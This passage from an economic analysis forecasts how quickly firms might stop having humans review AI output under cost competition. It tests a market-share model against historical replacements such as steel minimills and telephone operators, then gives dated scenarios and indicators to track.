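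A κ of 1 is more useful as a stress test than as an estimate. Stripe drew the figures from its top customers, so they leave out AI companies that grew slowly or failed, and Stripe benefits from making its customers look good. Much of these companies' revenue also comes from products that did not exist a few years ago. An insurer without reviewers would have to take customers from a costlier firm selling the same thing, which Cursor did not have to do.

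Growth among ordinary firms that use AI has been much slower. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked records of AI spending to employment at 21,559 American firms. It compared each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later reached a similar level of spending. Over the first 24 months, headcount was 10.2% higher at the firms that spent most on AI per employee, and no different at the rest.

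This result also counts against the idea that firms will expand without hiring. The heaviest users took on more engineers, salespeople and customer-service staff, and their entry-level employment rose by 12%. Sales may have grown faster than headcount, but the study does not measure this. Adopters were larger, more technical and faster-growing than other firms before they adopted AI. Comparing them with later adopters reduces this problem, but firms may still adopt AI when they are about to expand for other reasons.

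Studies of revenue and innovation find a similar link but don't establish its cause. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* reports on research in which companies whose public statements described their AI systems most concretely had revenue growth 8 percentage points higher than those whose descriptions were vaguest. Several broader measures of AI adoption had a weaker link with growth once the researchers allowed for industry, size and earlier growth. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) finds that firms with AI patents grow significantly faster than firms with other kinds of innovation, but it finds no economy-wide effect yet.

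AI News (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which over 90% of firms reported that AI had not measurably changed their headcount in three years. None of these studies separates firms with human oversight from firms without it, so they show how fast firms using AI grow but not whether cheaper, unreviewed work wins customers.

Even a firm that needs no new staff would face other limits, such as computing power. Stripe points out that the cost of serving a customer rises with use, and two-thirds of the companies on the Forbes list of leading AI start-ups charge at least partly by use. In the running example, this cost is minor. A shortage would matter more, because if a firm suddenly wants a hundred times as much capacity, its supplier may have none to spare.

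Customers can also be slow to switch. A company that changes its claims processor has to wait for its contract to end, transfer its data and retrain its staff. Stripe says AI companies now build corporate sales in their first year, which used to take a decade, but selling to a company's software team is easier than replacing the firm that pays its claims.

Customers' trust may take the longest to win. A rival without reviewers has to persuade customers that its work is reliable, and where mistakes take years to appear, it can't prove this quickly, however much it spends. The rival may also keep its savings as profit instead of passing them on to customers, which is the explanation Biondi and colleagues favour for the fall in κ since 2000.

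A κ above 0.40 is therefore plausible for young firms that sell purely digital work and whose customers can check the result at once and cancel at any time. For established firms in insurance, health or finance, the 2025–2026 data don't justify a κ beyond the earlier range of 0.075 to 0.40.

### When rivals can buy the same models

Large productivity gaps have lasted in the past partly because weaker firms couldn't easily copy stronger ones. Good management and experienced staff take years to build. AI is easier to copy, at least for now. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions and involving little new capital. A firm with oversight can subscribe to the same model as its rival, so the model itself gives neither an advantage.

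The running example assumes that firms adopt AI at the same time and use it equally well, so the whole cost gap comes from review. A firm that adopts AI later than its rivals, or uses it less well, would have a further cost disadvantage unrelated to oversight. Attributing that disadvantage to oversight would overstate the gap that oversight causes.

Access to the same models affects speed in two ways. New competitors without reviewers can enter cheaply and in large numbers. They are then more likely to compete with one another and push prices down towards their own costs, which makes the full price cuts in the cash calculation more realistic. But a firm with oversight can also close the cost gap whenever it likes by ending review.

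The reward for dropping review grows with the cost gap. In the earlier example, the firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 95. At an AI-handled share of 0.3, review makes up about 8% of its costs, and dropping it would raise yearly profit from 5 to 12.5. At a share of 0.9, review makes up 62% of costs, and dropping it would raise profit to 64. The firm could make these gains before any rival cut its prices, but these figures exclude the losses that reviewers prevent.

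Few owners would keep oversight if dropping it would raise profit thirteenfold and keeping it would use up their cash in 15 months. A very large cost gap is therefore more likely to end oversight because firms drop it than because firms with oversight lose customers or close. The earlier assumption that one firm in ten drops oversight each year may be reasonable at a share of 0.3 but is probably far too low at 0.9. If half the firms with oversight dropped it each year, their market share would fall from half to a tenth in 2.3 years, even if no customers switched firms. Nobody seems to have measured how this rate depends on the cost gap, so any figure for it is a guess.

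## Testing the method on past replacements of human work

The share equation uses a cost gap and a growth response to predict how many years a more expensive way of working will take to lose most of its market. Before applying it to oversight, it is useful to compare its predictions with past replacements. The four cases are steelmakers with different furnaces, two exchanges that sold the same contract, a telephone company with few rivals, and airlines whose pilots belonged to a strong union. Only the steel case has a measured cost gap, so the equation can't predict a number of years for the other three. Those cases can still show whether it describes the right process.

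### Steel minimills

Integrated steelworks make iron from ore and coke in a blast furnace, then turn it into steel. Minimills are much smaller and mostly melt scrap in an electric furnace. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) compares the two using census records of American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. After adjusting for differences in input and output prices, minimills were about 7.5% more productive on average. This case is about a whole production method rather than one human role, but it removed a great deal of human work. Between 1960 and 2000, the industry's workforce fell from about 500,000 to 100,000, while its output fell only from 130 to 110 million tons.

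By 2002, minimills had about half of the whole market. Their share of hot-rolled bar, one of the simpler products, was 24% in 1977, 40% in 1982 and 81% in 2002. The odds of a ton of bar coming from a minimill rose 13.5-fold in those 25 years. With a cost gap of 0.075, the share equation gives 87 years for the same rise at the highest growth response (κ = 0.40) and 463 years at the lowest (κ = 0.075). To match the actual rise, κ would have to be about 1.4, above even the stress-test value of 1 derived from the fastest-growing AI companies.

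Part of the error comes from measuring the cost gap by productivity alone, which leaves out what plants pay for their inputs. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that integrated producers faced input prices almost 20% higher in 1982, after energy prices had risen sharply, and that their wages were on average 6% higher. Their figures imply that materials made up about 68% of sales and labour about 20%, so the full cost gap in 1982 was about 0.21. Using this gap shortens the prediction to between 31 and 165 years. The method would do worse with more typical prices, because the difference in input prices was unusually large that year.

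Selection in steel was faster than predicted even though the cost gap was ordinary. New plants probably explain much of the remaining error. The κ estimates of Decker and colleagues measure how existing plants grow, shrink and close, but not how much business new plants take. In steel, plants that opened between 1982 and 1992 took 20% of the market, and most of them were minimills. A forecaster who uses the same κ for an industry that is easy to enter will therefore predict too late a date.

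The older technology declined because integrated plants closed or shrank, and none in the data ever became a minimill. The movement of business between plants, including openings and closures, accounted for more than half of the industry's productivity growth, compared with 9% in the typical American industry that Dosi and colleagues studied. About 9% of companies owned both kinds of plant and produced 43% of the industry's output, and they could still switch technologies by closing one kind and running the other. A firm can stop reviewing AI output without scrapping a plant, so the steel case probably overstates how much of the decline in oversight would come from closures.

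Falling prices put pressure on the integrated plants that made bar. Between 1982 and 1984, prices for bar and ingots fell by 10% more than prices for sheet, while minimills were gaining share in those products. In the cash example from the previous section, a price cut of that size ruins a firm in four years. Plants with 18% of the steel market, most of them integrated, closed between 1982 and 1992, which is roughly the timescale the example suggests.

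Minimills advanced more slowly in sheet, which needs higher-quality steel, and in 1997 they still made only about 15% of it. Integrated plants that specialised in sheet in 1963 were about 31 percentage points more likely to survive to 2002 than those that specialised in bar. A single predicted date for the end of integrated steelmaking would have been too late for bar and too early for sheet. Forecasts about oversight could fail in the same way if they combine work for which unreviewed AI is good enough with work for which it isn't.

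The half-life of abnormal profits gives an even worse prediction than the share equation. Minimills' prices were 80% above their marginal cost in 1963 and 10% above it in 2002. Their markup therefore halved about once every 13 years, whereas a λ of 0.5 implies that an abnormal profit halves every year. The comparison is imperfect because a markup is not a profit rate and because minimills kept renewing their advantage by improving their methods. Even so, the half-life is unsuited to a lasting cost advantage like theirs.

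### Bund futures

A Bund future is a contract to buy or sell German government bonds on a later date at a price agreed now. LIFFE, a London exchange where brokers traded face to face, launched one in September 1988. DTB, an electronic exchange in Frankfurt, launched an almost identical contract on 23 November 1990.

*How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) follows the contest month by month. DTB had nearly 20% of trading by July 1991, after leading German banks agreed to support its market. Its share stayed at about 30% from 1992 to 1996. The two exchanges had equal shares at the end of 1997, and by mid-July 1998 London had clearly lost the contract.

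The share equation cannot produce this pattern with a constant cost gap, because the odds barely moved for four years and then more than doubled in one. Even with a κ of 0.40, a change that fast would require trading in London to cost eight times as much as trading in Frankfurt.

The actual cost gap is unknown. DTB's fees averaged 0.52 Deutschmarks per contract and LIFFE's 0.94, but each contract was for 250,000 Deutschmarks of bonds, and the fee was only part of the cost of trading. Floor trading needed an extra broker, but DTB required larger deposits on average, and its clearing house paid no interest on them. A large order could also move the price against the trader, by an amount that depended on how many others were trading. Cantillon and Yin do not combine these costs into a total for each exchange.

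Fees alone cannot explain the timing either. In September 1997 both exchanges stopped charging them on the Bund, and DTB overtook LIFFE within months.

Traders prefer the exchange where most others already trade, because they can buy and sell there with less effect on the price. This network effect protects the established exchange at first and speeds up its decline once enough traders leave. Cantillon and Yin (2007) concluded that DTB won mainly because new rules let firms in other countries trade on it without a German office. They revised this conclusion in *Competition between Exchanges* (2010), a draft that replaced the 2007 paper, where they found that the new rules had only a marginal effect on membership. They found that DTB gained from the German banks' support, from traders who cared less about an active market or wanted DTB's other products, and from firms that had belonged to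 neither exchange. They also estimate that letting firms belong to both exchanges delayed London's defeat by a few years.

Most firms that use AI don't have such strong network effects. A policyholder, for example, gains little from choosing the same insurer as everyone else. But payment networks and online marketplaces do, so several years of stable market share would be poor evidence that their human oversight will last. In 1996, a forecaster who fitted the share equation to the previous four years would have concluded that floor trading would last indefinitely.

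The trading floor lost its customers before LIFFE switched to electronic trading. LIFFE's Bund trading became fully electronic after August 1998, and the rest of the exchange followed in 1999.

### Telephone operators

Early telephone companies employed operators to connect each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, opened its first automatic exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that automatic exchanges served 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed on 4 June 1978.

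For most of this time, AT&T was a regulated monopoly with hardly any rivals that could take its customers. The share equation therefore predicts that its operators would keep their jobs forever, but all the change happened inside the firm.

AT&T's share of American telephones rose from 51% in 1907 to 63% in 1917, even though it still relied on operators and a few independent companies had already adopted Strowger's switch. The argument about competition would suggest that its share should have fallen. The rise is only weak evidence that operators were no handicap, because AT&T was also buying independent companies and refusing to connect its network to those it didn't own.

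The case does give a rate of change within a firm, and it is slow. I assumed earlier that one in ten firms with oversight drops it each year. If AT&T had converted a tenth of its remaining manual telephones each year from November 1919, only 40% would still have been manual by the second half of 1928. AT&T didn't reach 40% until 1940. In the 1930s, it converted about 5% of its remaining manual telephones a year.

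Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay largely to how many other activities depended on operators. Operators timed calls for billing, helped callers who had the wrong number and handled emergencies. Automatic switching needed new telephones, directories and accounting, and customers had to learn to dial. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T printed letters next to the digits on the dial.

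Their model shows how such connections can block a profitable change. Each activity, such as billing, involves a task of its own and also call switching, and costs

1 − (α/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − β if both use the same method

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of having them fit together. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when both tasks are manual and 0.65 when both are automatic, but automating only call switching raises the cost to 0.90. The firm would therefore reject that first step on its own, even though automating both tasks cuts costs by almost a quarter before counting the investment.

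How far this applies to oversight depends on what the reviewers do. If they only approve or reject results, the firm can remove the job without changing anything else. If they also explain decisions to customers, train junior staff or keep records that auditors need, the firm must first find other ways to do that work.

Differences between towns explain much of the later delay. The number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers, so a town with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion possible connections. Relying on operators was therefore far more expensive in a big city than in a village. By 1940, AT&T and the remaining independents had at least begun to automate 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study but only 7% of those outside the largest 500. Feigenbaum and Gross do not give the cost per call of the manual and automatic systems, and a single national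 cost gap would have hidden the differences between towns anyway.

AT&T's engineers expected automation to reduce the need for operators by 70–80%. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate the actual reduction in smaller cities at nearly 50%, although their regression coefficient (−0.443 in logarithms) corresponds to about 36%. Even after successful automation, companies still needed people for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

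Regulation and monopoly don't seem to explain why the change took so long. Regulators often let telephone companies raise their charges to cover the cost of automatic equipment, which gave AT&T a reason to install it. In Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephone service, the change took 64 and 79 years.

More competition might not have helped. Feigenbaum and Gross cite evidence that cement plants with more competitors are less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns, because each plant sells too little to recover the investment. That argument applies less strongly to oversight, since dismissing reviewers requires little investment.

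### Flight engineers

The flight engineer is the closest of the four cases to human oversight. The engineer sat behind the two pilots and monitored the aircraft's systems. By the late 1960s, manufacturers were building jets that two pilots could fly without an engineer, and the dispute was about whether a third person still made those jets safer.

Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* describes the 737 as Boeing's first jet designed for two pilots. United Airlines received its first 737 in February 1968, but opposition from pilots' unions forced it to fly the type with three crew members until 1981. According to the Air Line Pilots Association's *Aviation's Safeguard*, Boeing itself required three at first, partly because of the union's policy. In both accounts, the third crew member stayed at least partly because of the unions.

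The dispute ended with a government inquiry. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that the inquiry was part of a deal that averted a pilots' walkout in March 1981. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) held public hearings, and its members rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights. In July they concluded that two people could safely fly the new McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 without a third.

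The wording of the question probably mattered. *How Many Pilots?* explains that the union claimed three pilots were safer than two, not that two were unsafe in a cockpit designed for two, so both sides could have been right. If a regulator asks whether an AI system is safe enough without a reviewer, the answer may be yes even though a reviewer would still prevent some accidents.

The cost gap is unknown here too, and it would have depended on which airlines carried a third crew member. If every competitor had to carry one, there was no gap between them, just as there is none when a law requires oversight from every firm. United flew its 737s with a third crew member for 13 years and stopped in the year of the task force's finding. That timing suggests the finding was decisive, though United may have had other reasons. A forecaster could not have predicted the 1981 change from profit persistence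 or the growth response, and would have had to follow the union's negotiations and the politics of air safety.

### Predicted and actual times

The predictions use the share equation with κ between 0.40 and 0.075.

| Case | Cost gap (d) | Predicted time | Actual time | How the older way ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimills go from 24% to 81% of hot-rolled bar | 0.075 (productivity only) | 87–463 years | 25 years (1977–2002) | Integrated plants closed or lost share |
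| The same, with 1982 input prices and higher wages | about 0.21 | 31–165 years | 25 years | As above |
| Electronic trading reaches half of the Bund market | Unknown | None | 7 years (1990–97) | The London floor lost its customers, then its exchange went electronic |
| AT&T puts 60% of its telephones on automatic exchanges | Unknown | Never, without rivals | 20 years (1919–40) | The same firm automated |
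| United flies its 737s with two crew members | Unknown | None | 13 years (1968–81) | The same airline dropped the role |

The equation predicted too slow a change in the one case with a numerical prediction. It was also too slow for AT&T, because it allows for no change within a firm. Adding a constant yearly rate of within-firm change would correct that, but the rate assumed earlier was about twice AT&T's. A constant rate would also have missed United's long delay and sudden change.

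The adjustments a forecaster should make differ from case to case. For an industry like steel, the forecaster needs to include the business that new competitors take. In a market with network effects, past market shares can be misleading, and the support of a few large customers may matter more than a small difference in fees. At a firm like AT&T, the forecaster needs to know which other activities depend on the human role. Where a regulator or union has kept the role in place, the date of replacement depends mainly on when that protection ends.

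### Replacements that did not happen

People remember these four cases because the replacement succeeded. Historians rarely write about human roles that survived the same pressure, and leaving those roles out makes replacement look more certain and faster than it is.

Suppose that cheaper methods threatened ten human roles. Four of the roles disappeared after an average of 20 years, and the other six are still there after 30. A researcher who studied only the four would expect a threatened role to last 20 years. If the yearly risk of disappearing is constant and the same for every role, the better estimate divides all the years at risk by the number of disappearances:

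(4 × 20 + 6 × 30) / 4 = 65 years

The second pilot would be one of the six. In *Going It Alone* (Werfelman, 2018), Joe Houghton, a training manager at Airbus, said that flying with one pilot was probably the next logical step for airlines, though its success would depend largely on public attitudes. Airliners still carry two pilots, and ALPA argues that they should continue to.

The Bund story also includes a failed challenge by LIFFE, which introduced its own version of DTB's successful future on medium-term German bonds in January 1993. LIFFE did not offer a cheaper technology, but its failure shows how hard it can be to take an established market from another exchange.

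Choosing hot-rolled bar for the test has the same effect, because minimills won that market. The κ of 1.4 needed to match that case is therefore probably too high for a typical replacement. Sheet steel would have given a much lower figure.

The bias can also make replacement look slow. Feigenbaum and Gross studied AT&T because its automation took so long, and quicker changes may attract less attention when they cause little trouble. They mention that farmers rapidly adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, because it required no major changes in how they farmed.

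A fairer test would start with a list of human roles that were under cost pressure in a given year, such as 1970, and follow all of them, whether or not they were replaced. It would need the cost gap for each role, measured before anyone knew the outcome. Until someone assembles such a list, these cases are better evidence of how the method can fail than of how long a typical replacement takes.

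## Combining the steps into a dated forecast

A firm stops overseeing an activity when it drops the oversight, loses the business to a rival without oversight, or closes, whichever comes first. A forecast needs a yearly rate for each.

1. Choose one activity in one industry and find out how much of it is under human oversight now.
2. Estimate the AI-handled share of costs (a) and how it will change.
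3. Calculate the cost gap (d), after subtracting the losses that oversight prevents.
4. Estimate how many firms drop oversight each year, how fast customers leave (from κ and d), and how many extra firms close.
5. Add the three rates and turn the total into a curve of how much oversight remains.
6. Repeat with slow and fast values for the uncertain inputs.

### Adding the rates

Suppose that each year 10% of firms with oversight drop it, 2% of their business goes to rivals and 1% of them close. The fraction of oversight left after one year is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.873. Adding the percentages would give a loss of 13%, which is slightly too high because it counts some losses twice. After n years 0.873ⁿ of the oversight is left, so half is gone after 5.1 years. With the 10% drop rate alone, half is gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 = 6.6 years, and a tenth remains after 22 years.

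Rates do add exactly once each yearly percentage p is converted to −ln(1 − p), which turns 10% into 0.105. Then

total rate = drop rate + κ(1 − s)d + closure rate

oversight left = starting oversight × exp(−sum of the yearly total rates)

The middle term comes from the share equation. It grows as rivals gain share, so a forecaster has to update s, the share under oversight, at each time step. Monthly steps in a spreadsheet are accurate enough.

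The κ estimates already include closures at ordinary cost gaps. The closure rate should therefore be set to zero unless rivals cut prices so deeply that firms with oversight run out of cash. In that case, the calculation assumes that the closed firms' customers go to firms without oversight.

### Three scenarios

All three scenarios describe an invented industry that starts with 90% of its activity under oversight. In the minor-share scenario, AI handles work that makes up 30% of costs throughout. In the growing-share scenario, that share starts at 30% in 2027 and rises by ten percentage points a year until it reaches 90% in 2033. The near-total scenario is for firms that sell little besides digital work. It starts in January 2029, about a year after the extrapolations of the Remote Labor Index reach 90%. Each year of delay in AI's progress would make this scenario's dates a year later.

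| Input | Minor share | Growing share | Near-total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-handled share (a) | 0.3 | 0.3 rising to 0.9 | 0.99 |
| AI error rate, and share of the loss firms bear | 1%, all | 1%, all | 1%, a tenth |
| Cost gap (d) | 0.05 | 0.05 rising to 0.43 | 2.0 |
| Yearly drop rate: slow | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Yearly drop rate: middle | 10% | 10% rising to 25% | 50% |
| Yearly drop rate: fast | 25% | 25% rising to 50% | 75% |
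| Extra closures a year: slow, middle, fast | none | none | none, 20%, 50% |

κ is 0.075, 0.225 or 0.40 in every scenario. The 5% drop rate is roughly the pace at which AT&T replaced manual telephones in the 1930s, and 25% is close to the fall in human review at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Rates above 25% are guesses, and so are the closure rates. These run from no extra closures, if rivals keep their savings as profit, to half of firms a year in a price war.

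| Scenario | Half of the oversight has gone | Nine-tenths has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Minor share | 2029–2040 (middle case 2033) | 2034–2069 (middle case 2047) |
| Growing share | 2029–2038 (middle case 2031) | 2032–2059 (middle case 2036) |
| Near-total | 2029–2031 (middle case 2029) | 2029–2035 (middle case 2030) |

Each range runs from the result with every input at its fast value to the result with every input at its slow value. The ranges are not confidence intervals, and the true date could fall outside them.

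In the minor-share scenario, the loss of customers brings the halfway date forward by only three months compared with the 10% drop rate alone, so the date depends mainly on what firms decide about their own reviewers.

None of the dates applies where oversight pays for itself, as it did in the earlier example with 5% errors and full liability.

The dates also assume that every firm in a scenario has the same chance of dropping oversight. If half the firms drop it at 5% a year and half at 25%, the average starts at 15%. A constant 15% rate would leave a tenth of the oversight after 14 years, but reaching that point would actually take 31 years, because the firms that still have oversight are increasingly those with the 5% rate. Legal protection has a similar effect. If the law guarantees review for a fifth of the activity now under oversight, the loss never reaches nine-tenths, while the halfway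 date in the growing-share scenario is only about a year later. Estimates of when nine-tenths of oversight will be gone are therefore much less reliable than estimates of when half will be gone.

### Which inputs matter most

The growing-share scenario is best for comparing the inputs because all of them have some effect there. In its middle case, nine-tenths of the oversight is gone after 9.1 years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

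| Input | Values compared | Years until nine-tenths has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Drop rate | fast, slow | 5.3 to 22 |
| Time AI takes to reach 90% of costs | 3 years, 12 years | 8.0 to 11.3 |
| Cost gap | no prevented losses subtracted, no gap at all | 8.2 to 10.3 |
| Growth response (κ) | 0.40, 0.075 | 8.4 to 9.8 |
| Persistence coefficient (λ) | 0.35, 0.75 | 9.2 to 9.5 |

The drop rate matters far more than anything else. Even a κ of 1.4, the value needed to match the rise of steel minimills in hot-rolled bar, shortens the time only to 6.6 years. Much of the effect of AI's progress also comes through the drop rate, which is assumed to rise with the AI-handled share. The cost gap probably matters more than its row shows, because firms have more reason to dismiss reviewers when it saves them more money. If no firm ever dropped oversight by choice, κ and the cost gap would determine the date.

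λ makes almost no difference once the other inputs are set. It doesn't appear in the formula for the total rate at all. The last row gives it a role by letting the price gap that customers see approach the full cost gap at the speed λ implies. Raising λ from 0.35 to 0.75 then delays the result by about four months. In the near-total scenario, λ also affects how soon firms run out of cash. If slower price cuts halved the closure rate in the middle case, from 20% to 10%, the delay would be under three months. The best-measured input is thus the least useful one, and a forecaster with limited time should spend it on how often firms drop oversight.

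### How well models forecast profits

These dates deserve no more confidence than profit forecasts do. In the forecasting test mentioned earlier, Mundt and colleagues moved their twenty-year window forward a year at a time and averaged the errors. The table compares their mean-reversion model, fitted to each company separately, with a forecast that every future year's return will equal the latest one.

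| Years ahead | Average error, mean reversion (points of return on assets) | Average error, no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 3.19 | 3.27 |

The no-change forecast was more accurate for the first two years and only slightly less accurate after that. A version of the model that gave every company the same long-run return and spread did better, beating the no-change forecast by about 0.3 points six years ahead, though not significantly one year ahead. More conventional time-series models, including relatives of the equation behind λ, had average errors above 100 points because a few companies had estimated coefficients above one, which made their forecasts grow without limit. These models still came last when Mundt and colleagues left those companies out.

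Mean reversion does better in other tests. Evans, Njoroge and Ow Yong (2017) built a partial adjustment model with additional predictors and a method less sensitive to outliers. It forecast profitability more accurately than three existing models at every horizon they considered.

Estimates of how fast profits return to normal disagree. When Mundt and colleagues applied the type of model that Fama and French had used, they found that profits closed only 18% of the gap each year, compared with 38% in the original study. That implies a half-life of 3.5 years and a λ of 0.82, which is higher than the range of 0.35 to 0.75 chosen earlier. Using 0.82 would change the forecast dates above by months at most.

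An average error of 3.2 points six years ahead is slightly larger than the 3 points that oversight cost the firm in the first worked example. Conditions were also favourable, since the sample contained only large, surviving companies with decades of accounts. Mundt and colleagues add that survival is hard to predict. The oversight forecast depends on predicting both survival and managers' decisions, so it should be less certain than a profit forecast. A sensible precaution is to record a no-change forecast alongside it, in which oversight stays at its present level, and to compare the two after two years.

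### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Review rates are the most useful indicator because they come closest to measuring the drop rate. In the minor-share scenario, the share of activity under oversight at the end of 2028 would be 81% in the slow case, 73% in the middle case and 50% in the fast case. A random sample of 1,000 outputs has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to distinguish these three cases. It is too large to distinguish the minor-share scenario from the growing-share scenario, whose middle case gives 70% at the same date.

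Software has the most public data, but the results depend heavily on definitions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of accepted agent-written code changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. Oversight therefore increased in the public projects it studied. But such comparisons can reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human review for 84% of agent-written changes in popular projects, but notes that people may inspect code without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors who had not previously owned any of the code got about 80% of their AI-assisted changes accepted without explicit review.

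A forecaster therefore needs one source that keeps its definition fixed. Amplifying, a public tracker of coding agents, reported that a human had reviewed 55.7% of accepted agent-written changes in significant projects in May and early June 2026. Ten weeks later, it put the figure at 45.5%. If that pace continued, about two-thirds of the remaining review would disappear each year, faster than in any case of the minor-share scenario. But the samples contained only 230 and 268 changes, so the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points even if the changes were independent. A forecaster would need several more readings before treating the fall as a trend.

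Review can also weaken without becoming rarer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Better code could explain some of these changes. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed that approvals rise with experience but did not find the expected decline in the effort reviewers put into comments. Planting known errors in the code would measure any decline in review quality more directly.

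Outside software, a repeated survey could track human oversight. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 36% of respondents said that humans approve most AI actions before they happen, 26% that humans review selected actions afterwards, and 11% that humans step in only after an alert. Because 20% did not know, a change of a few points in the next poll would be weak evidence that oversight had changed.

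A forecaster can tell whether rivals pass on their savings by tracking the price of a finished job rather than the hourly rate. *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt* (Colliander, 2026) reports that corporate clients want AI savings to appear on their legal bills, while law firms keep raising hourly rates. If a job takes half the time and the rate rises by 10%, the client still pays 45% less. The article also reports that companies' own lawyers expect to take over more of the work. If they do, a law firm could lose business without any rival gaining it.

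Gains in market share are a weak signal while AI handles little of the work. In the middle case of the minor-share scenario, lower costs would lift rivals from 10% of the market to only 10.1% in a year. In the near-total scenario, they would reach about 15%, even if no other firm dropped oversight or closed. News of fast growth is also hard to interpret. *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) reports that a new commercial law firm worked with over 150 clients in its first six months, but a client count doesn't show the firm's market share or how much its lawyers review.

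The first two scenarios differ in the AI-handled share. Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* reports that detectable agent-written changes rose from under 1% of code changes in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. That yearly pace is more than twice the one in the growing-share scenario, but Greptile sells tools for this market, and its figures measure a share of code changes rather than of costs.

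| Scenario | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Minor share | AI handles more than half of firms' costs by the end of 2028, or the share under oversight is above 81% or below 50% |
| Growing share | AI still handles about 30% of costs at the end of 2028, or the share under oversight is above 81% or below 47% |
| Near-total | Two years after AI takes over nearly all the work, more than 46% of it is still under oversight |

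A court ruling or insurance rule that made firms pay for most of the harm would also undermine the near-total scenario, because its cost gap depends on firms paying for only a tenth. If the price of finished work stayed level for two years while unreviewed rivals' costs fell sharply, the closure rates of 20% and 50% would be too high. Firms could still dismiss their reviewers while prices stayed level, so stable prices alone would not justify a later date.
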